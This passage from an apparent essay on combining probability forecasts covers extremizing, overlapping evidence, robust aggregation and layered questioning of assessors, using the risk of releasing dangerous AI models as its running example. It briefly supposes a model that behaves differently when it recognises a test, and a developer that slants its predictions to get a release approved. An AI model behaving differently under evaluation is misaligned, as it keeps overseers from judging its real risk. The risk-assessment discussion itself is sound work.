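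Satopää and colleagues find the measurement error framework implausible because it requires forecasters to apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. Some AI assessments do seem to fit that description, such as when two teams score the same test logs. Their own model does not account for assessors who misread their evidence or are overconfident. Real disagreements probably involve both mistakes and different information, and a decision-maker who attributes them entirely to different information will move too far from the average.

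The model also applies less directly to rare harms because it assumes a prior of 1/2, and moving away from a low prior can mean moving towards 50%.

### What a single measure of overlap misses

In models that use normal distributions, the discount for overlap doesn't depend on what the assessors report, but in other models it can. Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987), which shares its title with Zeckhauser's paper, studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. It covers normally distributed quantities and events with two outcomes, such as coin flips, and reports surprising effects on the combined belief.

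A coin-flip example shows that overlap can have odd effects. Two assessors want to know the bias of a coin, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Each sees two flips, one of them shared, so they see three different flips in all. Each reports only the probability that the next flip lands heads.

- If both report 3/4, each saw two heads, so all three flips were heads and the combined probability is 4/5.
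- If one reports 3/4 and the other 1/2, the shared flip must have been heads. There were two heads and one tail, and the combined probability is 3/5.
- If both report 1/2, either the shared flip was heads and both private flips were tails, or the other way round. Writing θ for the coin's bias, the probability of these reports is θ(1−θ)² + θ²(1−θ), which equals θ(1−θ). This depends on the bias in the same way as one head and one tail, so the decision-maker learns no more about the coin than either assessor already knew.

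The assessors share exactly one flip in all three cases, but the decision-maker can recover all the private evidence in two of them and gains nothing from it in the third.

Even complete information about how the reports are distributed may not be enough. Satopää and colleagues describe a structure with four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D. One assessor learns only whether the situation is in the pair A and B, and the other learns only whether it is in the pair A and C. These two facts are independent. The table gives two sets of invented probabilities of a harm in each situation.

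| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 2% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Second set | 6% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The prior is 2.5% in both sets. In situation A, both assessors report 3% under either set, because the average for A and B is 3%, and so is the average for A and C. Each assessor's report is also the same under both sets in every other situation. But both assessors report 3% only in situation A, where the probability of harm is 2% in one set and 6% in the other. To tell the sets apart, the decision-maker would need to know how often harm followed when both assessors reported 3%.

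## Extremizing and what justifies it

Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from a reference point than the assessors' average. The overlap formula in the last section does this, with a factor that depends on the correlation between the assessors. The general rule is

pooled log-odds = l₀ + α × (average log-odds − l₀)

Here α is the extremizing factor and l₀ is the log-odds of the reference point, or anchor, which should normally be the prior. A factor below 1 pulls the average back towards the anchor. Few people derive the factor from a correlation. Powell, Satopää and colleagues say in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that researchers typically choose the value that would have most improved past forecasts.

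Researchers use the term "extremizing" in different ways. Some apply α to the log-odds of the average probability instead of the average log-odds. Powell and colleagues do this because a report of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds. Douven (2026) notes in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that "extremizing" sometimes means averaging log-odds instead of probabilities, because that can also push the result away from 50%.

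### Why an average allows for too much ignorance

The main argument for extremizing starts from the way a careful assessor deals with missing evidence. Take the earlier example of 1,000 AI models, 20 of them dangerous, and two assessors whose tests err independently. When the first assessor's test flags a model, that assessor doesn't know what the other test would show. Out of every 100 models that the first test flags, the second would flag 14, of which 43% are dangerous, and pass 86, of which 5.8% are dangerous. The assessor's report of 11% is the average over these two cases:

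14% × 43% + 86% × 5.8% ≈ 11%

The report is as low as 11% because the model would probably pass the other test. In this sense, each assessor allows for not knowing the other test's result.

Now suppose the second assessor's test flags the same model. The second assessor also reports 11%, to allow for the chance that the first test would pass it. Each assessor is therefore allowing for uncertainty about a result the other already knows. Someone who knew both results would say 43%, but the average of the two reports is still 11%. Doubling the average's distance from the 2% base rate, measured in log-odds, gives the correct 43%.

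Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) argue in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that people state confidence based on what they know individually, so the average of their statements doesn't reflect what they know together. Lichtendahl and colleagues attribute the same effect to the prior. Every report gives the prior some weight, so averaging two reports counts it twice, and extremizing removes the extra weight.

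The argument works only if each assessor lacks evidence that the other has. If both ran the same test, neither knows what a second test would show, and 11% is the correct probability. A decision-maker who doubled the distance anyway would report a 43% probability of danger for models of which only 11% are dangerous.

Assessors with different evidence can still share an important unknown. For example, perhaps nobody can tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer, the institute and the outside evaluator will then all allow for that possibility, and combining their reports does not settle it. The pooled probability should keep this allowance in full, however many assessors there are.

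The argument also works only if the assessors allow for evidence they might be missing. An overconfident assessor ignores that possibility and reports what the available evidence seems to show. Extremizing the average of several such reports makes the error worse.

### Whether extremizing requires different evidence

Extremizing can be right even when the assessors have the same evidence, because differences in evidence are not the only reason an average can be too moderate.

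The other reason Baron and colleagues give is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 1%, and two assessors misjudge the log-odds by 2 in opposite directions. They report 6.9% and 0.14%, and the average is 3.5%. The errors don't cancel, because a report can be several percentage points above 1% but at most one point below it. Random error therefore tends to push an average of probabilities towards 50%. It doesn't do this to the median, or arguably to the average of the log-odds. Ignorance of other people's evidence affects all three, so Baron and colleagues suggest using the median to tell the two effects apart.

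*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, compares the median and mean of human forecasts on a benchmark of 498 questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Taking the median instead of the mean improved the general public's score from 0.1586 to 0.1450. For superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, the score improved only from 0.1123 to 0.1110. The median probably helped the public more because the public makes larger random errors.

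A record of underconfidence also justifies extremizing. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and events to which an assessor assigned 20% have happened 36% of the time, while events assigned 5% have happened 2.4% of the time. In log-odds, this assessor moves only half as far from the base rate as the evidence justifies. A decision-maker should double that distance, even when consulting no other assessor.

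These factors multiply. Tammet and colleagues simulate two sources that each state half the log-odds they should, and find that the right extremizing factor is 4 when the sources have separate evidence. A factor of 2 corrects the understatement, and another factor of 2 adds up the evidence. If the sources had identical evidence, the factor would be 2.

Correcting for random error or underconfidence adds no evidence. In the example with reports of 6.9% and 0.14%, a perfect correction brings the average back to 1%, the probability the evidence supported. Agreement among several assessors gives the decision-maker a reason to be more confident only if the assessors know different things.

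However, "what the assessors know" has to include the results of their own reasoning, as in the earlier example of the two doctors who separately worked out the same dosage.

For a rare danger, correcting for random error and correcting for differences in evidence can move the average in opposite directions. Suppose the prior is 0.1% and the average is 3.5%. The correction should lower the average if random error has pushed it up towards 50%, but raise it if each assessor has found different worrying evidence. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities corrects for much of the random error first, so that α can correct for the differences in evidence.

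### Evidence that everyone has seen

Extremizing from a fixed anchor breaks external Bayesianity because the assessors' weights sum to α instead of 1, so evidence that everyone receives counts α times.

Suppose the prior is 1%, three assessors each report 3%, and the decision-maker extremizes from the prior by a factor of 1.5, which gives 5.1%. The developer then publishes incident logs with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the decision-maker updates the pooled figure on the logs, it rises to 21%. If the assessors update first, each reports 13.4%, and extremizing from the old prior gives 38%. The second method multiplies the pooled odds by about 11 instead of 5.

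The remedy is to move the anchor whenever everyone learns something.

| Method | Anchor | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update on the logs | 1% | 21% |
| Update on the logs, then pool | 1% | 38% |
| Update on the logs, then pool | 4.8% | 21% |

The anchor of 4.8% is the prior after updating on the logs. The logs now add the same amount to the anchor and to the average, so the distance between them stays the same and α doesn't multiply the shared evidence. In general, the anchor should be the probability that the shared evidence alone supports, written earlier as s:

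pooled log-odds = s + α × (average log-odds − s)

This also solves the problem of assessors who all have the same evidence. If two assessors ran the same test and both report 11%, the anchor is also 11%, so the distance to extremize is zero and no factor can change the answer.

A decision-maker who moves the anchor should choose an α that reflects only the correlation between the assessors' private findings. Lowering α because the assessors read the same file, and then moving the anchor to allow for that file, corrects for the same overlap twice.

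A simple average gives too much weight to shared information. Peker (2022) addresses this through incentives, by putting experts in a group with non-experts and paying the experts for the accuracy of the group's average instead of their own forecasts. In theory, the experts then exaggerate their private information to offset the excess weight. Because their reports are already exaggerated and no longer their honest probabilities, a decision-maker who extremized them again would overshoot.

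### Measuring from one half or from the prior

Much of the literature defines extremizing as moving a probability away from one half, towards the nearer of 0 and 1. Lichtendahl and colleagues object to this definition and recommend measuring from the base rate instead. They give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast because it is further from the base rate, but the usual definition counts it as less extreme because it is closer to one half. The later version of their paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, repeats the recommendation.

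The anchor matters little when the base rate is close to 50%, but for rare dangers it can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the average. The table shows the results of doubling the log-odds distance of a 3% average from several anchors.

| Anchor | Result of doubling the distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% |
| 0.5% | 16% |
| 1% | 8.7% |
| 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

If the prior is 1%, assessors who report 3% have found worrying evidence. Extremizing away from the prior raises their 3% to 8.7%, while extremizing away from one half lowers it to 0.1%, which is below the prior. The two results differ by a factor of about ninety. Extremizing away from one half lowers every figure below 50%, so it treats even a report far above the base rate as reassuring.

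Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that several well-known extremizing methods either assume a prior of one half or leave the prior out. The researchers who proposed these methods mostly tested them on questions with much higher base rates than an AI catastrophe would have. A decision-maker who takes a formula from this literature should check what prior, if any, it uses.

Finding the right anchor is hard when there is no historical frequency to use. One option is the assessors' own estimates from before they examined the model. Another is an estimate from people with a good forecasting record but no special knowledge of the case, which would reflect what is publicly known. Both options leave the right anchor uncertain, and the table shows how much that uncertainty matters.

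### When to move the average back

Sometimes the correct probability is closer to the prior than the average is, or on the other side of the prior. Moving the average toward the prior, or past it, is called antiextremizing.

This happens in the earlier example of two assessors who each see two flips of a coin, one of them shared. When one reports 3/4 and the other 1/2, their average is 62.5%, which is further from the prior of 50% than the correct 60%. If they had seen four separate flips, the same reports would imply three heads and one tail, and the correct probability would be 66.7%. Lichtendahl and colleagues use this example to show that sharing evidence can turn a case for extremizing into a case for antiextremizing.

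Even when assessors have separate evidence, whether to extremize can depend on which average the decision-maker starts from. Suppose, in the two-test example, that one test flags a model and the other passes it, so the reports are 11% and 1%. The average probability is 6%, and the correct figure is 5.8%, slightly closer to the base rate of 2%. The average of the log-odds gives 3.4%, which must be extremized by a factor of 2 to reach 5.8%. Applying that factor to the 6% average would give about 17%.

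The reports in that example bracket the base rate, meaning that one is above it and the other below. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* found that bracketing is a useful warning sign. On several public data sets, its method antiextremized in 18% to 73% of cases, and much more often when the forecasts bracketed the base rate. In the paper's earlier version, the forecasts came from three machine-learning models trained on the same records of home loans or used cars. Such models probably share more information than most groups of human experts do, so the percentages may not apply to people.

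Antiextremizing can also be right when every report is on the same side of the prior, either because the shared evidence was more alarming than the reports or because the assessors are overconfident. The earlier example, where three reports of 3% justified only 1.1%, is a case of the first kind. For the second, suppose three assessors use the same evidence and all report a probability twice as far from the prior, in log-odds, as that evidence justifies. The correct factor is then 1/2, and with a prior of 1%, three reports of 3% pool to 1.7%.

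### Tests on forecasting questions

Extremizing has usually improved forecasts in tests on real questions, though by varying amounts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. Their formula multiplies the average log-odds by a single factor, and it was more accurate than several widely used ways of combining forecasts. Given the data, plausible values for the factor ranged from about 1.2 to 3.9.

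*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, which introduced the model of a pool of tiny pieces of information, includes a smaller test in which Satopää and colleagues combined forecasts from 44 superforecasters on 123 events, 23 of which happened. Averaging the probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.132, and averaging the log-odds gave 0.128. The paper's own method, which estimates how much the forecasters know and how much of it they share, scored 0.123. Always forecasting the overall frequency would have scored 0.152.

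The same paper reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. It attributes this to the team members knowing a great deal and working together, so that each forecast already contains most of what the team knows. Forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly also seemed to need less extremizing, which fits the theory. But not every group of superforecasters needs so little. On the benchmark in *AIA Forecaster*, an extremizing factor of 1.72 would have given the best score for superforecasters.

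The forecasting website Metaculus offers a larger set of questions. The table shows results for 899 of its yes/no questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. The log score is the logarithmic rule described earlier with its sign reversed, so lower is again better. The "formula factor" comes from a theoretical argument by Neyman and Roughgarden and rises from 1.29 for two forecasters to about 1.73 for a large crowd.

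| Method | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Log-odds with a fitted factor of 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log-odds with the formula factor, measured from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Log-odds with the formula factor, measured from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

About 36% of the questions resolved as "yes". Moving the anchor from 50% to 36% improved the Brier score by as much as extremizing from 50% had. This supports using the base rate as the anchor, though nobody knew the exact rate until the questions had resolved.

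Other results from the same website are less favourable. On a set of 847 questions, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 barely improved the Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, and worsened the log score from 0.370 to 0.386. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it is more sensitive to a factor that is too large. By the website's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident afterwards, so a factor fitted to the early questions would be too large for the later ones.

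Recent tests use AI systems as forecasters. The system in *AIA Forecaster* makes ten separate forecasts for each question. Averaging them gave a Brier score of 0.1140 on the 498 questions, and extremizing the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, improved it to 0.1085. Applying the same factor to the log-odds of the average probability gave 0.1076. The best factor in hindsight was 2.27, higher than the superforecasters' 1.72.

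The ten forecasts all came from the same system, so the higher factor doesn't necessarily mean that they drew on very different evidence. The report presents the adjustment as a remedy for the biases of language models, including their reluctance to give probabilities near 0 or 1. An improved score can't show which distortion the factor corrected, so it is weak evidence that agreement between the forecasts deserved extra weight.

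Douven asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Weights learned from 160 earlier questions gave better forecasts on 94 later ones than any single model or simple average. This doesn't isolate the effect of extremizing, because the learned methods could weight the models differently as well as shift the pooled forecast. The study also found that some models' training data probably contained the answers to older questions. The leading models' advantage over smaller ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training had ended. For the same reason, an extremizing factor fitted to the older questions could be wrong for new ones.

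A single extremizing factor moves the whole group's average, so it can't shift weight towards a well-informed minority. Powell and colleagues add a term that depends on whether a few forecasts lie far to one side of the rest. They use past outcomes to determine whether the term favours or discounts that minority. Their method predicted better than its competitors on geopolitical and general-knowledge questions, but three assessors provide too few forecasts to measure the distribution well.

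### Factors chosen in hindsight

Critics object that many of these improvements come from choosing the factor after seeing the answers. Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, some factor will always improve their scores, but it may not improve the next set. The Metaculus data give this objection some support. When the factor was estimated from the latest 100 questions and then applied to new ones, the results over about 200 questions were almost the same as for the median and the plain average of log-odds.

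The objection doesn't explain all of the evidence. *AIA Forecaster* fixed its factor at √3 in advance to avoid this problem, and extremizing still improved the score. On Metaculus, the formula factor used no outcomes and did about as well as the fitted one. The method that Satopää and colleagues tested on superforecasters estimates the overlap from the current forecasts alone, without fitting to past answers.

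Fitting a factor on one set of questions and using it on another is harder. *AIA Forecaster* scaled the log-odds of its forecasts with values learned from a different benchmark. The resulting Brier score was 0.1104, better than the 0.1140 without any correction but worse than the 0.1076 from the fixed factor. Values learned from other questions in the same benchmark gave 0.1071. The right correction appears to depend on the questions and the forecasters. In simulations by Tammet and colleagues, even the best single factor did not match the ideal forecast when two sources shared half of their evidence.

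These tests also provide little evidence about very small probabilities. In *AIA Forecaster*, most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Changing a forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.000024, as does changing 0.5% to 0.1% for an event that doesn't happen. A factor can therefore look good on a benchmark even if it is badly wrong for rare events.

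There are no past AI catastrophes to fit a factor to, so a decision-maker would have to borrow one from questions about elections, wars or company announcements. With a prior of 1% and an average of 3%, the range of 1.2 to 3.9 from the geopolitical forecasts gives a pooled probability between 3.6% and 45%. If three assessors are calibrated and their errors are not negatively correlated, the normal model limits the factor to 3, which gives 22.5%. A larger factor would need some other justification, such as evidence that the assessors understate what they know.

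## Pooling when the overlap is unknown

A decision-maker who cannot estimate how much the assessors' evidence overlaps can look for a pooling rule that does tolerably well whatever the overlap is. In this approach, which researchers call robust aggregation, the decision-maker compares how each rule performs across all the evidence patterns they consider possible and chooses the one with the best worst-case result.

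*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) sets up the problem for a single yes/no event. An evidence pattern consists of the event's prior probability and the probability of each combination of evidence the assessors might see, both if the event happens and if it doesn't. The class is the set of patterns the decision-maker thinks possible. The benchmark is an imaginary "omniscient expert" who knows the true pattern and sees everyone's evidence. The loss is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome.

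A rule's regret is its extra average loss over the omniscient expert's under the worst pattern in the class. This extra loss equals the average squared distance between the rule's answer and the omniscient expert's. It is as if the decision-maker announces a rule that uses only the reports, and an opponent then picks the pattern that maximizes the rule's extra loss.

If the class contains every possible pattern, the opponent can pick the earlier example of two random bits, where both assessors always report 1/2. No rule then has a regret below 1/4, and always answering 1/2 achieves 1/4 without using the assessors' reports. To do better, the decision-maker has to assume something about the evidence.

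### Two assessors

Arieli and colleagues first suppose that one assessor knows everything the other knows, and perhaps more, but the decision-maker can't tell which one it is. Averaging the two reports then has a regret of 0.0625. In the worst case, the prior is 1/2, one assessor has learned nothing and the other has learned the outcome, so the average is always 1/4 away from the truth. Trusting whichever report is further from 1/2 is worse, with a regret of at least 0.071, because the less informed assessor sometimes reports 20% when the better informed one reports 70%.

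The rule with the lowest possible regret, about 0.0225, is a compromise between these two. It weights each report p by 1/(p(1−p)), or by the square root of this if the reports are more than 40 percentage points apart.

In the other case, the evidence is independent given the outcome. The multiplicative pool would then be exactly right, but it needs a prior, which the decision-maker doesn't have. Arieli and colleagues use the average of the two reports as a guess at the prior, which gives a regret of 0.0260. Adjusting the guess slightly reduces the regret to 0.0250.

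They also prove that no rule can get below 0.0225 in this case. Suppose the prior is either 19% or 81%, and both assessors report 50%. If the prior is 19%, both found evidence for the event, and the correct answer is 81%. If the prior is 81%, both found evidence against it, and the correct answer is 19%. The reports are the same in both cases, so the decision-maker can do no better than 50%.

For two reports p and q that are within 40 points of each other, the rules for the two cases turn out to be the same formula:

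pooled probability = pq(2 − p − q) / (p(1−p) + q(1−q))

A decision-maker with two low reports therefore doesn't need to know which case applies. For small probabilities, the result is close to the harmonic mean, 2pq/(p+q), which is nearer the lower report than the higher one. Reports of 1% and 20% give 2.1%, compared with 4.8% for the logarithmic pool and 10.5% for the linear pool.

These guarantees are of little use for rare harms. If the prior is 1%, someone who ignores the assessors and answers 1% has a regret of at most 0.0099, less than half of the 0.0225 that the best rule guarantees. The formula also returns 3% whenever both assessors report 3%, but if their evidence is independent and the prior is 1%, the correct answer is 8.7%. This mistake adds little to the regret because the squared error is small and such agreement is uncommon.

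### When the prior is unknown

Arieli and colleagues show that adding assessors doesn't make up for not knowing the prior. As the number of assessors with independent evidence grows, the lowest regret that any rule can guarantee rises back towards 1/4.

Suppose a large number of assessors report, with three-quarters of them saying 75% and the rest 25%. If the prior was 50%, you would expect this pattern if the event is going to happen. But the prior could instead have been 70%, with about 96% of the assessors expected to say 75% if the event were going to happen and three-quarters if it weren't. In that case, the same reports show that the event won't happen. Anyone who knew the prior could tell which case applied.

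*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies a harder version in which the assessors have evidence about a hidden condition that makes the event more or less likely, but no direct evidence about the event. Weather forecasters, for example, measure the state of the atmosphere, which doesn't settle whether it will rain. The earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias has the same structure. The hidden condition can take two values, and the decision-maker doesn't know how likely the event is under either.

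When two assessors' evidence is independent given the hidden condition, a weighted sum of log-odds has a regret of 0.0255, and no rule can have a regret below 0.0234. The older rules that Chen and colleagues tested all have regrets above 0.03 in this setting. In the original setting, a weighted sum of log-odds has a regret just under 0.0226. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) had already shown that a computer can efficiently find a near-optimal rule for the original setting.

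Chen and colleagues also ask how much it helps to know how often each assessor gives each report. If one assessor knows everything the other does, these frequencies show which one to follow, and the regret falls to zero. If the assessors' evidence bears directly on the event and is independent given the outcome, the frequencies reveal the prior, because a calibrated assessor's reports average out to the base rate. If the evidence could be related in any way, the frequencies don't help, and the regret stays at 1/4.

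### Limits on the correlation

A decision-maker may be able to put limits on the overlap without knowing it exactly. According to Frongillo and colleagues, Levy and Razin (2022) study a decision-maker who fully understands each information source on its own and faces a restricted set of possible correlations between them.

The normal model from the section on overlap shows roughly what such limits achieve, though it isn't Levy and Razin's own method. Suppose three assessors report 3%, the prior is 1%, and the decision-maker is sure that the correlation is between 0.2 and 0.8. The correct figure is then between 3.5% and 10%, and choosing the midpoint, about 6.8%, minimizes the largest possible error. An official who would delay a release at a risk of 3% doesn't need to know the correlation more precisely, because the whole range is above that threshold, but an official with a threshold of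 5% does.

### Following a random assessor

Neyman and Roughgarden instead measure performance as a share of the possible improvement. They take how much a rule reduces the average squared error compared with always answering with the prior, and divide it by how much someone with all the evidence would reduce it. This keeps a rule from looking good only because the harm is rare. However, *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* objects to such ratios and reports experiments in which they were a poor guide for choosing a rule.

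With no restriction on the evidence, no rule can guarantee any share above zero. A natural restriction is that assessors are substitutes, meaning that each further assessor's information is worth less the more the decision-maker already has. Under the simplest version of this condition, picking one of m assessors at random and adopting their report guarantees a share of 1/m. This holds because, when the assessors' information is added one at a time, each assessor's information adds no more than it would be worth alone. The separate values therefore sum to at least the combined value, so the average assessor's information is worth at least 1/m of the combined value.

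Neyman and Roughgarden prove that under this condition no rule based on the reports can guarantee more, even if the decision-maker knows the prior. Their proof uses secret sharing, a method from cryptography for splitting a secret into pieces. With three assessors, each gets one piece, and a random draw decides whether one, two or all three pieces are needed to work out the answer. If the draw is one, every assessor knows the answer. Otherwise, a single piece reveals nothing, so all three report the prior. The reports are useful only a third of the time. The condition still holds, because before the draw each extra piece adds exactly one third to the chance of knowing the answer.

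### A stronger substitutes condition

Secret sharing satisfies the simple condition because that condition constrains only averages over the draw. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore propose a stricter condition, called projective substitutes. For any two groups of assessors, one group can predict what the other would estimate from its own combined evidence. The condition requires that this prediction get no less accurate when both groups learn one more assessor's information. Neyman shows that the condition holds whenever the quantity of interest is a sum of independent findings, however the assessors share those findings.

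The table gives the share of the possible improvement that each method guarantees under the stricter condition.

| Assessors | Random assessor | Average | Average, extremized from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

The shares fall as the number of assessors grows because the benchmark includes everyone's evidence. With two assessors, no rule can improve on the figures for the average if the prior is unknown, or on those for the extremized average if the prior is known.

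The extremizing factor is the "formula factor" from the Metaculus test, 1.29 for two assessors and 1.42 for three. It is a compromise between assuming identical evidence and assuming independent evidence. Suppose the quantity is a sum of three findings, and the decision-maker doesn't know whether the three assessors have the same evidence or one independent finding each.

| Extremizing factor | Share if the evidence is identical | Share if it is independent |
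|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | −300% | 100% |

A factor of 3 is exactly right when the assessors' evidence is independent, but when their evidence is identical, it makes the squared error four times what it would be without any assessors. A factor of 1.5 does equally well in both cases. The recommended factor of 1.42 is slightly lower because it also accounts for other patterns of overlap.

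The guarantee applies to extremizing the average of the reported probabilities. With a prior of 1%, three reports of 3% become 1% + 1.42 × 2% = 3.8%. Applying the same factor to the log-odds, as in the Metaculus test, gives 4.7%, but the guarantee doesn't cover that method.

### When assessors are not substitutes

The condition fails when one assessor's information makes another's more valuable. This is a realistic worry for AI models, since many harms require several things to go wrong. Suppose a harm happens exactly when a model is capable of an attack and its safeguards fail. The two are independent and each has a probability of 10%, so the prior probability of harm is 1%. The institute learns whether the model is capable, and the developer learns whether the safeguards fail.

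Learning either fact alone reduces the average squared error by 0.0009. Learning the second reduces it by a further 0.009, ten times as much. If both facts are bad news, each assessor reports 10%, although the two facts together show that the harm is certain. The average of the reports is 10%, extremizing it by a factor of 1.29 gives 12.6%, and even the multiplicative pool gives only 55%.

Discussion may not reveal the problem. Neyman considers two people who exchange estimates until they nearly agree, and asks whether they end up close to what they would believe if they shared all their evidence. In the example of two random bits, they agree on 1/2 from the start and learn nothing. Under another substitutes condition, near-agreement implies accuracy, but the proven bound is loose. If their final estimates typically differ by 0.2 percentage points, the theorem guarantees only that their typical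 distance from the fully informed answer is at most about 32 points.

### Asking more questions

Even knowing the full evidence pattern may not be enough if the decision-maker sees only the reports. In the earlier example where each of m assessors has one private signal and all share another, Neyman shows that the best possible rule achieves a share of 4m/(m+1)², which is 75% for three assessors and 33% for ten.

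Frongillo and colleagues get around this limit in that example by asking one assessor to predict another's report. Their general method handles cases where any group of assessors may share findings that the others lack, provided that the findings are independent, average zero and add up to the quantity of interest.

Suppose three assessors estimate by how many millions of dollars the damage from an AI model will exceed a prior estimate. There are five findings.

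| Effect on the damage | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| +2 | All three |
| +1 | Developer and evaluator |
| +1 | Developer only |
| +3 | Institute only |
| −1 | Evaluator only |

The correct total is 6. If asked only for their own estimates, the developer would say 4, the institute 5 and the evaluator 2. These average 3.7 and sum to 11. In this method, each assessor instead states what they would add to the earlier answers. The assessors know what kinds of evidence their colleagues have but don't see the evidence or hear the answers.

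1. The developer estimates the total and says 4.
2. The institute estimates how far the total will exceed the developer's answer. It expects a total of 5. The only finding it shares with the developer is the +2, so it expects the developer to say 2. It answers 3.
3. The evaluator estimates how far the total will exceed the sum of the other two answers. It expects a total of 2. It expects the developer to say 3, because they share the +2 and the +1. It expects 0 from the institute, because that answer covers only findings that the developer lacks, and the evaluator knows none of those. It answers 2 − 3 − 0 = −1.

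The answers add up to 4 + 3 − 1 = 6, the correct total, because each finding is counted only in the answer of the first assessor who knows it.

A question's order of reasoning is the length of the chain of beliefs it involves. Estimating the total is order 1. The institute's question is order 2 because it involves predicting an order-1 answer, and the evaluator's question is order 3 because it involves predicting the institute's answer. If the decision-maker pays the assessors according to the squared error of their answers, the only equilibrium is for them to answer honestly.

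Accuracy improves steadily with the number of questions. If the decision-maker can ask only d questions of n assessors, they can at best guarantee that no more than a fraction 1 − d/n of the variance is left unexplained. With three assessors, that is 67% after one question, 33% after two and zero after three.

High-order questions are hard to answer, so Frongillo and colleagues also limit the order, and the number of people each question involves, while allowing any number of questions. For three assessors, order-1 questions leave up to 25% of the variance unexplained, but order-2 questions leave 2%. The decision-maker asks each assessor for an estimate and, for each pair, asks one assessor to predict the other's estimate. The best formula is 6/7 of the sum of the estimates minus 4/7 of the sum of the predictions. In the example, the predictions are 2, 3 and 2, so the formula gives 5.4, close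 to the correct 6. With 100 assessors, the unexplained share is 96% at order 1 and at most 7% at order 10. In general, the order has to exceed roughly the square root of the number of assessors before the error becomes small.

### Predicting what the others will say

Simpler methods ask each assessor for just two numbers, their own estimate and a prediction of what the others will say. Chen and colleagues cite Palley and Soll (2019) as one of several works that use people's beliefs about other people's answers in this way. For probabilities, the prediction can stand in for the probability that the shared evidence alone supports, which the known-overlap formula needs as its anchor.

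The earlier example of two tests for dangerous models, with a base rate of 2%, shows how well this works. Two assessors both report 11%. If they ran the same test, each expects the other to report 11%. If they ran independent tests, each thinks the model probably passed the other's test, and so expects the other to report 2.4% on average.

| | Each report | Each prediction | Pool using the prediction as anchor | Correct probability |
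|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same test | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Independent tests | 11% | 2.4% | 38% | 43% |

The two rows have identical reports but different predictions. The pool for independent tests is slightly too low because an assessor whose own test flagged the model thinks danger is more likely, and so expects the other test to flag it more often than usual. Findings that are independent given the outcome are therefore dependent while the outcome is unknown, which is also why the method of Frongillo and colleagues is only approximate when applied to log-odds.

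A decision-maker can check assessors' predictions of each other's reports as soon as the reports arrive, but may never be able to check a forecast of a catastrophe. Checking is useful because assessors may have reasons to mislead. A higher prediction raises the anchor and lowers the pooled probability, so a developer that wants to release its model could exaggerate how worried it expects the others to be. Scoring the predictions against the actual reports would discourage this.

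Predictions help less when the assessors' information is complementary. In the example of the attack and the safeguards, an assessor with bad news reports 10% and predicts that the other will report 1%. The pooled estimate is then 55%, which is better than 10% but far from the correct 100%.

### Refining an assessor's forecasts

A decision-maker who knows in which situations each assessor gives each report can sometimes combine assessors without asking them anything further. In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) use this information to build a forecaster that is calibrated and at least as informative as a chosen assessor.

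In their example, three situations are equally common. One assessor reports 30% in situations 1 and 2, and 70% in situation 3. The other reports 10% in situation 1, and 60% in situations 2 and 3. Both are calibrated, so the probabilities in situations 1 and 2 must average 30%. Since the probability in situation 1 is 10%, the probability in situation 2 must be 50%. The new forecaster can therefore report 10%, 50% and 70%, which is more informative than either assessor's reports.

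This doesn't always work. In the earlier example with situations A, B, C and D, two different sets of probabilities fitted all the reports, so no such calculation could tell them apart. Tang and Zhang show that a computer can efficiently find the best refinement if the new forecaster may randomize its reports. If it must always give the same report in the same situation, even checking whether an improvement exists is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected.

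### What follows from bare probabilities

If three calibrated assessors each report 3% and the decision-maker knows nothing else, the correct pooled probability could be almost anything, depending on the prior and the overlap. The average of 3% is a reasonable summary of their judgments, but it is not an upper bound on the risk.

Robust rules don't change this, because their guarantees limit the average error over many cases, and the error in any one case can be much larger. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo et al., 2026) likewise finds that the best performance a decision-maker can guarantee without knowing the evidence pattern can be strictly worse than that of a Bayesian who knows it.

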